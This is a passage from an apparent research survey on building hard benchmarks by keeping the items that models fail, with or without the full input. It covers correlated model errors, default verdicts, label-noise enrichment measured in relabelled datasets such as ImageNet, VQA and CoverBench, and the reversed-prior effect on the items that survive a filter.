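The first term is the overlap expected under independence, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets of claims. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found a correlation of about 0.25 for text answers to false claims.

Other researchers have found similar or higher values. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families inference tasks with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.33 on a task with two possible answers and 0.39 on one with three. On the three-answer task, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the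 same formula, two judges with an error correlation of 0.33 carry as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

These models had the full input, and nobody has reported the correlation for CoverBench's two models with the context hidden. It could well be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or a base architecture. Starling was fine-tuned from a descendant of Mistral 7B, which was made by the same company as Mixtral.

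If the two models in the earlier examples have a correlation of 0.25 instead of being independent, adding the second model raises label noise less but also catches fewer of the compromised items that the first one missed. With both models at 60% accuracy, noise rises from 5% to 9.1% instead of 10.6%. At 90% accuracy, it rises to 57% instead of 81%. In the pool where 30% of the items are compromised, the compromised share of survivors is 4.3% instead of 1.7%, and the filter keeps 23% of the pool instead of 18%.

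Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using simple classifiers that judge claims true or false from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

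With three or more models, even the pairwise correlations are not enough to predict how often all of them fail. For example, three guessers could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three fail on 12.5% of items. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, they never all fail together. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail on 25% of items.

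*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The measurement rests on only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a builder who requires many models to fail should count the joint failures directly instead of multiplying error rates.

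A filter applied to real questions shows how far off the arithmetic can be when it assumes independent errors. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed four-option questions about long passages if two of three models answered them correctly without the passage. If errors were independent and the same 30% of items were compromised before filtering, only 1.4% of the survivors would be compromised, and a new model without the passage would score about 0.26, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Starting with 60% compromised would raise the expected score only to 0.28.

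Eltahir and colleagues also tested eight models that they had not used in the filter. Without the passage, these models kept 44% of their accuracy on average. That is an accuracy of roughly 0.35, since the models in the study averaged about 0.8 with the passage. The three filter models probably all missed some of the same ways to answer without the passage, and the other models may have had ways that none of the three shared. More runs of the same three models would solve neither problem.

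### Default verdicts

Two models' guesses are most dependent when both models give the same fixed verdict on every claim they can't check. With the context hidden, two models that followed the wording of CoverBench's evaluation prompt would answer "Incorrect" every time, so both would fail on exactly the claims recorded as true. The filter would then select items by label alone and would not measure difficulty, memorisation or shortcuts.

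A model that partly defaults to one answer shows a milder version of this effect, which an ordinary accuracy figure can hide. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, without evidence. It was right on 71.0%, but it recognised 84.6% of the refuted claims and only 42.1% of the supported ones. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders, the model defaulted to "false" more often. It then recognised 93.7% of the refuted claims and 13.1% of the supported ones, but its overall accuracy fell only to 67.8%.

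Those figures imply that supported claims would be heavily overrepresented in any set made from the model's mistakes. Supported claims are 32% of the pool, but they would be 64% of the claims that Qwen3-14B got wrong with the names in place, and 87% with the names masked. In a pool with equal numbers of each label, the shares would be 79% and 93%. Adding a second model with the same recall and independent errors would also raise the 79% to 93%, because the skew multiplies in the same way as label noise.

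Answering "supported" every time would be a new claim-only shortcut on a benchmark skewed this way. With 79% of the items supported, that strategy would reach 79% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 44.

Models can also default to "yes", as Gorbett and colleagues found in models' text answers. When given a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, models often accepted both. At the models' normal cut-off for saying yes, two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims on average. This fell to 13.3% when the researchers moved the cut-off so that the models said yes less often, which means that more than half of the apparent shared error came from the default.

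The simplest remedy is to keep equal numbers of surviving claims labelled supported and refuted, but this can discard many claims. In a balanced pool of 1,000 claims, a model with Qwen3-14B's recall would fail on about 290 supported claims and 77 refuted ones, so a balanced set could have only 154 items. If two such models both had to fail on a claim, and their errors were independent, the set would have about 24. If the model gave every claim the same default answer, one class would have no survivors, and no balanced set would be possible.

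Balancing the classes also doesn't stop the filter from raising the share of wrong labels within each class. Let T be the share of truly supported claims that a model recognises as supported, and F the share of truly refuted claims that it recognises as refuted. The filter multiplies the odds of a wrong label by F/(1 − T) among items recorded as supported, and by T/(1 − F) among those recorded as refuted. Both factors equal one when T + F = 1, which holds for any model whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, even if it strongly prefers one answer. Qwen3-14B's measured recalls for the two classes sum to 1.27. If these are close to its recalls against the true labels, and both classes start with 5% noise, noise would rise to about 7% among the supported items that survive the filter and 13% among the refuted ones.

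Probabilities give a benchmark builder more control than verdicts. Most open models can output the probabilities they assign to "true" and "false", and the builder can move the cut-off until the model classifies half of the claims as true. In a balanced pool, the model then misclassifies equal numbers of true and false claims, so the surviving claims are balanced and the builder doesn't have to discard any more of them. The builder needs to know that the pool is balanced, but doesn't need the label of each claim to set the cut-off.

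The builder must then decide which probabilities to keep. Keeping the items where the model is most confident that the recorded label is wrong would bring back the noise problem. On ImageNet, Guo ranked images by the classifiers' confidence in the recorded label and kept the lowest. Of those, 58% had a wrong label, nearly as many as in the strictest screen. For a claim-only filter, the better candidates are the items near the cut-off, where the model isn't confident either way. If the model gave every intractable claim a probability of one half and was confident about all the others, keeping the items near the cut-off would retain every intractable claim and leave the rate of label noise among them unchanged.

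Real models are not that well behaved. In an example from Lu and Setiawan, Qwen3-14B gave a probability of 1.00 that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19. When the country and the disease were masked, the model could not know who had developed a vaccine or for what, yet its probability of "true" was 0.00. A benchmark builder relying on that second number would have mistaken a default answer for firm knowledge. Also asking about the opposite claim, as Gorbett and colleagues did, would help catch such cases, because if a model rejects both a statement and its negation, neither answer is usable.

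## Relabelling studies of items that models fail

A builder normally can't count the mislabelled items that survive a filter, but researchers can if people have labelled the dataset a second time. They run the filter on the original labels, then use the second labels to count the surviving items that were mislabelled. The largest studies use photographs, because image datasets have the most complete second labels. Audits of text benchmarks have been less thorough, and one of them includes items from CoverBench.

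### Photographs that every classifier gets wrong

Guo's ImageNet figures come from the validation set, 50,000 photographs that two teams have relabelled in full. The annotators for ReaL (2020) accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, while those for ReImageNet (2026) started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet and counted an ImageNet label as wrong if the annotators had found no such object in the photograph. By that standard, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% under ReaL. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images, so even careful relabelling leaves some doubt about which labels are right.

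Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the images and tried hundreds of full-input failure screens. Some required more classifiers to fail, and others required one classifier to fail on several crops of the same photograph. The main results come from 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. The two middle columns of the table below are derived from Guo's published counts.

| Rule for keeping an image | All images kept | Mislabelled images kept | Correctly labelled images kept | Label noise |
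|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| One classifier (ResNet-50) fails | 24% | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11% | 44% | 7% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 3.7% | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

The last row illustrates the identity θ = πc/f. Among the 48,912 images on which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision, 5,410 had a wrong label, so π is 0.111. The strictest screen kept 1,833 of the images, including about 1,120 of the mislabelled ones, so f is 0.0375 and c is 0.207. The noise among the survivors is therefore 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or 61%. It is this high because the screen removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled images but only four fifths of the mislabelled ones.

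The share of wrong labels among the surviving images rose steadily as the screens became stricter, growing by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of images that survived halved (1.34 when Guo added classifiers and 1.49 when Guo added crops). Going from the ResNet-50 screen to the strictest one takes about 2.6 halvings. At a factor of 1.34 per halving, the share of wrong labels would rise from 28% to about 60%, close to the measured 61%.

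If the 66 classifiers had failed independently, practically no image of either kind would have survived all of them, so the about 715 correctly labelled survivors are images that classifiers find hard for shared reasons. Many of these are not what a benchmark builder wants, because they show several labelled objects and a classifier may have named another object that is really there. Such images make up 26% of all survivors. Only 11% of all survivors are correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

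More accurate classifiers also made worse filters. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the mistakes of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 42% of those of the most accurate classifier. The earlier formula predicts an increase, though Guo points out that this is largely the effect of strictness again, because a more accurate classifier leaves fewer survivors.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Guo fitted a curve that predicts the noise among surviving images from the share that survive and the noise in the pool. It worked well for new classifiers on the same photographs, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points across 213 screens built from image–text models and 181 built from models pretrained on very large collections. Guo also tested the curve on the selection rules of two published benchmarks, applied to ImageNet's validation images. For ImageNet-D's rule, under which four models must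 fail, the curve predicted 41.5% noise, and the measured noise was 41.4%. For ImageNet-Hard's rule, under which one model must fail on 324 different crops, it predicted 47.3%, and the measured noise was 53.6%.

The curve's prediction was far off for ImageNet-A, whose builders used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and let the classifier choose only among those. When Guo applied a version of the rule to ImageNet's own photographs of these classes, 2.3% survived, and 24.1% of the survivors had a wrong label, compared with the 60.4% that the curve predicted. When the classifier could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% survived and 28% of those had a wrong label, within four points of the prediction. Restricting the answers had removed two thirds of the survivors without much changing the share with wrong labels, because it removed correctly labelled and mislabelled images at similar rates.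 A claim-verification model chooses between only two answers, so the curve is a poor guide to how much label noise a screen would collect there.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the curve predicted too little noise. Only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong, yet about half of the pictures that survived the strictest screens were mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case). The classifiers kept a median of 47% of the wrong labels, close to the 53% on ImageNet, but they hardly ever failed on correctly labelled pictures, so mislabelled ones made up a large share of the survivors. A benchmark builder would face the same problem when screening fairly easy claims with a strong current model that could see the context.

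The curve's third miss was on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs that other researchers collected by ImageNet's procedure. An independent team had relabelled them and found 11.9% of the labels wrong. Among the 726 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 67% of the labels were wrong, while the curve predicted 46%. For the mildest screen, the curve was nearly exact, at 27%. Images that classifiers fail are therefore more often mislabelled in this new set too, but how much more often has to be measured for each pool.

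### Hard items among the errors

Full-input failures can still help identify hard items. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and nothing else. Thirty-six classifiers that had played no part in the selection averaged 79% on the whole validation set, 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444. Accuracy on the 444 was still 35 points below accuracy on the whole set, so the screen had found some images that really are hard. The check also removed photographs with several objects, so wrong labels alone don't explain the rise from 22% to 44%. The same procedure on ImageNet-V2 gave 23% before the check and 45% after it.

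This suggests that another way to build a hard benchmark is to collect models' failures and have people verify them. This takes a lot of work, since Guo's procedure yields one verified image for every 13 that survive the screen, but it can succeed. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear photographs of single objects after the screen. One annotator who checked 200 of the released images for Guo could decide on 140 and found a wrong label on 10% of those, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. People also removed images with debatable labels from ImageNet-Hard, but less successfully. For 32% of its ImageNet images that could be checked against ReImageNet, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct.

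Such errors can affect comparisons between models less than you would expect from how many there are. When Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images using only the objects that annotators had found, and left out photographs with no ImageNet object, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for answers that had been marked wrong under the old labels, but lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels. The ranking of the 103 models barely changed.

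### Questions that simple rules get wrong

Guo's classifiers received the whole photograph, whereas a claim-only baseline receives only part of its item. The study's closest equivalent to a filter with weak input is VQA-CE, a subset of the large VQA v2 dataset of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each VQA v2 question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people gave it, though a disputed answer may still be correct. For example, the official answer to "What is this man doing?" is "dissecting worm", which two people wrote, while others wrote "cutting specimen", "examining" or "science".

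In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) built VQA-CE from questions that simple rules get wrong. A program searched the training questions for combinations of words and objects that often went with one answer. For instance, if a question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, the answer is usually "tennis". The program found about 1.12 million such rules, each correct for at least 30% of the training questions it applied to. VQA-CE consists of the 63,298 validation questions to which at least one rule applies and every rule that applies gives the wrong answer. One asks what sport the field in the background is for, and the answer is soccer although there is a racket in the picture.

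Most of the rules therefore use the image. About 90% combine words from the question with objects that a detection program found in the photograph, and others use objects alone. Only about 50,000 use the question alone. The rules use only the presence of words and objects, so they miss information such as word order, the positions of the objects and the relations between them. A comparable model in claim verification would receive the claim and a list of keywords from the grounding context.

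Guo found that 40.2% of VQA-CE's official answers are disputed, compared with 19.2% in the pool. Guo also screened a sample of VQA v2 with six vision–language models that were given both the question and the photograph.

| Questions | Share of pool kept | Disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| All VQA v2 validation questions | 100% | 19% |
| Every applicable rule fails (VQA-CE) | 30% | 40% |
| One vision–language model fails | about a third | 44% (median) |
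| All six vision–language models fail | 13% | 66% |

The crude rules kept nearly as many disputed answers as a single full model that kept a similar share of the questions. A weak filter is not necessarily safe, because it can select the items on which annotators disagree even if it performs poorly on the task or doesn't process its whole input properly.

Part of the increase comes from VQA-CE having a smaller share of yes-or-no questions than the pool. Only 0.2% of these questions in VQA v2 have a disputed answer, compared with 20% of those that ask for a number and 34% of the rest. But a set made up entirely of the most disputed type would reach only 34%, so at least six points of the 40.2% must come from the rules missing disputed questions more often than others of the same type. A likely reason is that the rules predict common answers, while people tend to give many different uncommon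 answers when a question is vague.

The result is much weaker evidence about a claim-only filter on two-way claims. The argument for such a filter depends on the model guessing, but the rules do better than guessing. Combined into one classifier, they answer 42% of the questions correctly, although there are thousands of possible answers. They are therefore like the models in the earlier calculations that had partial information. The questions they fail can have a high proportion of doubtful labels without contradicting the claim that a model with no information leaves noise unchanged.

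Guo's measure of disagreement also hardly works for questions with two possible answers. If ten people can only say yes or no, at least five must give the more common answer, so the official answer can't count as disputed unless someone writes something else. The figure of 0.2% for yes-or-no questions may therefore miss a good deal of disagreement. It can't show that two-way labels are clean or would stay clean after filtering.

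A question-only model, which gets no image, would be a much closer match to the claim-only baseline. Dancette and colleagues trained one that scored 44% on the whole set but only 12% on VQA-CE, so it also fails on most of the questions that the rules miss. Neither study checked its failures for disputed answers. Because it fails on about 56% of all questions, the identity implies that at most about 34% (0.192/0.56) of its failures are disputed, a limit it would reach only if it failed on every disputed question. VQA v2's annotations are public, so anyone could rerun such a model and count the disputed questions among its failures.

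AdVQA, another set of questions about photographs, gave the opposite result. People wrote its questions to fool a model, and its builders kept those that succeeded. Guo expected more disputed answers than in VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2%. The mix of question types doesn't explain this, since the share was also lower among questions that asked for neither a number nor a yes or no (19.7% compared with 33.4%). AdVQA's builders had at least two other people check that each question was valid and could be answered from the image. Guo suggests that this check removed the ambiguous questions, but proposed this only after seeing the result. AdVQA also has different question writers and photographs, which might also explain the result. VQA-CE's builders selected questions automatically and did no comparable check. As with ImageNet-A, human review after the selection may matter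 more than the selection rule.

### Exam questions and inference pairs

Researchers had noticed the same problem in language data before anyone measured it this precisely. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a study of AFLite. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats this until few easy items remain. The researchers ran it with 18 language models on four datasets. Two of these, SNLI and its successor MNLI, include five annotators' verdicts on each item.

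When AFLite used a stronger language model, the items it kept had lower annotator agreement. The items it removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model it used. Unlike in Guo's study, the decline did not depend on keeping fewer items, because the number kept on these two datasets did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI items. Most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and guessing gives about 33%. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

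Their result partly supports filtering with weaker models, but all their classifiers used information from both the premise and the hypothesis, so they didn't test what happens when the premise is missing. They also found that a model fell several places in the rankings when they filtered the data with that same model. Mixtral's unusually large fall on CoverBench fits this pattern.

A full-input failure screen can pick up questions with missing information as well as those with wrong answer keys. In *FINEXAM-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of two professional finance exams. People with finance qualifications reviewed every question twice and corrected 36 answer keys. The team then tested 17 models and found 188 questions that all of them got wrong. Of these, 141 (75%) lacked information needed to answer them, usually a table or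 case description that several exam questions had shared and that was lost when the questions were separated. Only 25% of the questions in the whole benchmark had this fault.

| Questions | Number | Missing necessary context |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the 17 models | 6,578 | 10% |
| Medium | 2,183 | 39% |
| Hard | 1,437 | 74% |
| All 17 models wrong | 188 | 75% |

Questions with missing context were about nine times as likely as complete ones to be answered wrongly by every model. The reviewers had checked the answers and knew that some questions were incomplete, but they flagged these instead of inventing the missing parts. Expert review of the answer keys doesn't remove questions that nobody could answer from the text provided. The accidental omissions had the same effect as deliberately hiding the grounding context, so a builder who kept the models' failures as hard questions would have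 selected mostly for missing context.

Some complete questions were still hard. The best score on the hard group rose from 35% on all questions to 55% on the 372 complete ones, much like the rise from 22% to 44% on Guo's verified images. Only three of the 17 models beat guessing on those 372 questions. Many of the wrong answers were concentrated on one option, which could mean that models share a misconception or that some answer keys are still wrong.

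*Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions, is the best-known benchmark to accept only questions that models fail. That requirement favoured questions with wrong answer keys. Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

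The article reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI tools. FutureHouse concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. It released a smaller set of checked questions, which The Decoder identifies as HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, then did its own check and found 18%. The gap shows how much an error rate for expert questions depends on who judges them and how strictly.

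Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked explanation, and several models attempted it eight times. The team's own reviewers then made the decision. They accepted 668 questions as published. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to another 1,143, and the reviewers decided on the final versions. They marked the remaining 689 as uncertain because resolving them would have required rarer expertise, outside references or assumptions that the questions don't state.

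The repairs covered unclear wording and missing conditions as well as wrong answers, and an uncertain question may be fine, so this does not mean that three quarters of the answers are incorrect. The change in model scores gives a better idea of how much of the exam was faulty. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. If all of the overall gain came from those questions, they would make up very roughly a quarter of the exam. The revisions were also based partly on the models' attempts, which may have biased the corrected answers towards what models tend to say.

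These audits show that the exam had many faulty questions, but not how many were there because of the model check. To find that out, auditors would also have to examine a sample of the submissions that were rejected because models answered them correctly. Hard questions are also difficult for experts to write and review, so the exam would probably have had some faulty questions without any filter.

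### Claims that verifiers dispute

The audit by Seo and colleagues is the closest to the claim-only argument. They collected 1,749 claims from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, including 265 from CoverBench, and had four language models judge each claim with its context. At least one model disagreed with the recorded label on about 40% of the claims. A language model then checked, in three separate prompts, whether the reasoning behind the verdict was complete, coherent and faithful. Annotators reviewed the 344 claims (a fifth of the total) whose reasoning passed all three checks, and spent about four minutes on each.

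Two annotators judged the model's reasoning on each claim and noted anything debatable. If neither noted anything debatable, the claim counted as mislabelled when both found the reasoning correct, and as a model error when both found it wrong. All other claims counted as ambiguous.

| Outcome | Claims | Share of the 344 inspected | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
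| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Only one in five of these disagreements was a model error. A builder who had collected them as hard claims would have had a set with wrong or doubtful labels on four out of five items. However, the three tests had already screened out badly argued verdicts, so model errors must make up a larger share of the roughly 350 disagreements that nobody inspected.

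The audit can't measure enrichment as Guo did. The annotators looked for wrong labels only where a model had disagreed with the label, so every error they found was necessarily among the disagreements. This fixes c at 1 in the identity and gives 0.067/0.40, or 17% noise among all the disagreements. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, the annotators would not have checked it. Such errors would raise π and lower c, and there could be a good number of them, given how often image classifiers repeat wrong labels. The 6.7% is therefore a minimum. The annotators also saw the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have led them to accept a persuasive argument. They initially agreed with each other on only 52% of the claims and then reviewed many of those they disagreed on.

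Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed how some models ranked. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second to fifth among the nine models that Seo and colleagues compared. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, with its macro-F1 increasing from 72.7 to 85.4, while MiniCheck's increased only from 73.4 to 81.2. The comparison left out the four models that had helped find the errors, but the other models may still have benefited, because every corrected label had been proposed by at least one strong language model.

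Measured against the original labels, most models scored far below chance on the ambiguous claims. For example, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because benchmarks treat unclear cases differently. But the way the claims were selected would also produce low scores, since for each claim at least one strong model had disagreed with the label. If such claims stay in a benchmark, a model that resembles the ones used to find them will look worse than it is.

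The published breakdown for CoverBench shows how the labels changed overall, but not how many were corrected.

| CoverBench claims | Supported | Not supported | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 134 | 131 | not assessed |
| After the audit | 139 | 99 | 27 |

The number of corrections depends on how the 27 ambiguous claims were originally labelled. If all of them had been labelled "not supported", removing them would not have affected the supported group, which grew by five, so at least five labels must have changed from "not supported" to "supported". If all 27 had been labelled "supported", removing them would have shrunk that group to 107, and at least 32 labels must have changed to bring it up to 139. The net number of corrections is therefore between 5 and 32 of 265, or 2% to 12%. The total could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these figures.

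This range includes the audit's overall figure of 6.7%, so CoverBench may have been cleaner or noisier than the average benchmark. Its share of ambiguous claims was 10%, compared with 9% for the other 13 datasets. The corrections went in the direction one would expect if some of the supposedly false claims that the builders made from model answers were true. But at least five of the other datasets also had a net shift towards "supported", so this may not be the reason.

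Neither figure shows whether claim-only selection kept label noise down, because there is no matching figure for the candidate pool. The other benchmarks in the study can't provide that comparison, since they differ in subject matter and in how people labelled them. Seo and colleagues also discarded claims that were unclear without their context before the audit began, and annotators were probably most likely to disagree on those claims.

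## Experiments on what survives a partial-input filter

The case for a claim-only filter depends on whether items that a model gets wrong without the context still test it with the context. To check this, researchers give models the full input for both the items a filter keeps and the items it removes. Most of these experiments cover language inference, exam questions and questions about images. Models nearly always score lower on the kept items, but some of that difference comes from how the filter picks items and would appear even if the kept items were no harder to read.

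### Two early hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypothesis of each SNLI test item. They labeled the third of the items it got wrong "hard" and the rest "easy". They trained three leading inference networks on the ordinary training data, with both sentences, and scored each network separately on the easy and hard items. They did the same for MNLI.

| Network, given both sentences | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI easy | MNLI hard |
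|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The networks did 21 to 30 points worse on the hard items, though still far better than the 33% that guessing would give. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks relied heavily on telltale wording.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's task went wrong, points out that accuracy on the items a heuristic gets wrong counts only the gains from seeing more of the input. The study also reports the losses, which are items the heuristic gets right and the better-informed model gets wrong. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier was right on 67 of every 100 items. DIIN, which also sees the premise, got about 24 of the other 33 right and about 4 of the 67 wrong, so seeing the premise helped far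 more often than it hurt.

Yu and colleagues built ReClor from admission exams for law and business schools. Each item has a short passage, a question and four answer options. Their options-only filter used five language models, and they called a test question easy if any of the five got it right in all four training runs, which used different random seeds. Each model got between 200 and 245 of the 1,000 test questions right in all four runs. Combining the five models' results gave 440 easy questions and 560 hard ones.

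| | Options only, easy | Options only, hard | Full input, easy | Full input, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.3% | 21.3% | 72.0% | 32.3% |
| XLNet-large | 66.1% | 24.6% | 75.7% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.5% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained first on other exams | | | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students | | | 57.1% | 67.2% |

The models in the table are larger versions of three models used for filtering. Adding the passage and question to the input raised their scores by 3 to 10 points on easy questions and by 11 to 18 points on hard ones. The models were using the passage, but not well enough to make up for the loss of clues in the answer options.

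RoBERTa with the extra training and the students had similar overall scores, 65.1% and 63.0%. But RoBERTa did 25 points worse on the hard questions than on the easy ones, while the students did 10 points better. Only ten students took part, answering ten questions each, and the percentages imply that they got 24 of 42 easy questions and 39 of 58 hard ones right. The students' 10-point difference could easily be chance, but they would be very unlikely to score like this if they found the hard questions as much harder as RoBERTa did. The filter had mostly selected questions that are hard for models like the ones it used.

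### The reversed prior

A model's *prior* is the verdict it gives on a claim without seeing the context. A claim-only filter keeps only the items on which the selecting model's prior is wrong. If that model later sees the context but can't make sense of it, it may fall back on its prior, which would often be right on a random item but is always wrong on the items that survived its own filter.

Suppose a model reads the context correctly on 40% of items, whether or not its prior is right, and otherwise follows that prior, which is right 60% of the time. On random items it scores 76%, with 40% from reading and 36% from the prior (60% of the remaining 60%). If the filter keeps only items that the model's own prior gets wrong, it scores just the 40% from reading, which is worse than tossing a coin. The model reads equally well in both cases.

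The calculation also works backwards. If a model's accuracy is *f* with the context and *b* without it, the share of items it reads correctly is

r = (f − b)/(1 − b).

In the example, this is (0.76 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 40%, which is also the expected score on the model's own survivors. A lower score would suggest that the survivors really are harder, or that more of them have wrong labels.

Other models lose less accuracy, and how much they lose depends on how often their priors are wrong on the same claims. A second model with the same abilities, whose prior has an error correlation of 0.25 with the first model's, would have the right prior on 45% of the surviving claims and score 67%. This nine-point drop is larger than the average drop of 5.5 points on CoverBench for models that weren't used to build it.

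The VQA-CP benchmark shows the effect in an extreme form. It redistributes the questions of VQA v2 so that the usual answers to each type of question in the training data are unusual in the test data. For example, if "yes" is usually right for training questions that begin "Is there a", "no" is usually right for such questions in the test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy on the test questions with accuracy on questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers still applied.

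| Method, yes-or-no questions only | Usual answers | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 79% | 43% |
| Random answers in the training proportions | 70% | 26% |
| Random answers in inverted proportions | 55% | 83% |
| Standard network, barred from its favourite answer | 44% | 82% |

The standard network's score fell from 79% to 43%. Blocking its top answer raised its score on the reversed questions to 82%, although the network had learned nothing more about the images. Random answers in inverted proportions scored even higher on these questions, above every published method.

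The same trick would work on a benchmark that a claim-only filter had selected. Someone who knew which model did the filtering could run it on each claim and submit the opposite verdict, which would score 100% without the context. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, much as Jacovi and colleagues did with their random sample. They also advise focusing on questions with many possible answers, where the standard network fell only from 56% to 44%. Researchers can't follow that advice for claim verification with only two verdicts.

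An ordinary claim-only filter keeps both claims with misleading wording and claims with no useful cue on which the model happened to guess wrong. *HypoNLI* (2020) separates the two by examining the wording. Its hard items are those where every telltale pattern in the hypothesis suggests a label other than the recorded one, and its easy items are those where the patterns suggest the recorded label. A model that doesn't rely on the patterns should do about equally well on both.

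### Rewriting the context

How much the reversed prior matters depends on how often models default to the label suggested by partial input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by changing the premise and leaving the hypothesis alone. Their RoBERTa model, trained on SNLI, scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They chose test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, because the wording of those items was most likely to reveal the label.

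One item had the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl was in a lush green field, so the label was "contradiction". In the new premise, an ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. One researcher wrote the new premises, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. They made 50 items for each possible change of label.

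| Original label | Accuracy when the new label is entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

RoBERTa averaged 73% on the rewritten items, more than twice chance but well below its usual 91%, so the old cues still lowered its accuracy somewhat, particularly when neutral items became entailments. The word-based model scored only 16% when given both sentences, about half of chance, as expected when a model with poor comprehension relies on a prior that has been reversed.

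The pattern was similar on 300 two-way items from another task, in which models judge whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% and the word-based model 24%. The effect should also be small for a strong current model. If a model reads 90% of contexts correctly and otherwise relies on a prior that is right 60% of the time, it scores 96% on random items and 90% on items that its prior alone gets wrong.

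RoBERTa could have answered many of the original items from the hypothesis alone, but it usually changed its verdict when the premise changed, so it must have been using the premise. A filter that removes every item answerable from the claim alone can therefore discard items on which models do use the context. Still, a correct answer to one of these items can't show whether the model used the context.

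Removing items can also reverse a cue, as may have happened with negation in CoverBench's PubMedQA items. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this, and added that some easy items test real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggested balancing the cues across labels instead of trying to eliminate them. Rewriting contexts can balance the cues if the benchmark keeps both versions of each item, much like the small FEVER test set of Schuster and colleagues. However, someone has to write and check each new context.

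### Shortcuts that need both parts

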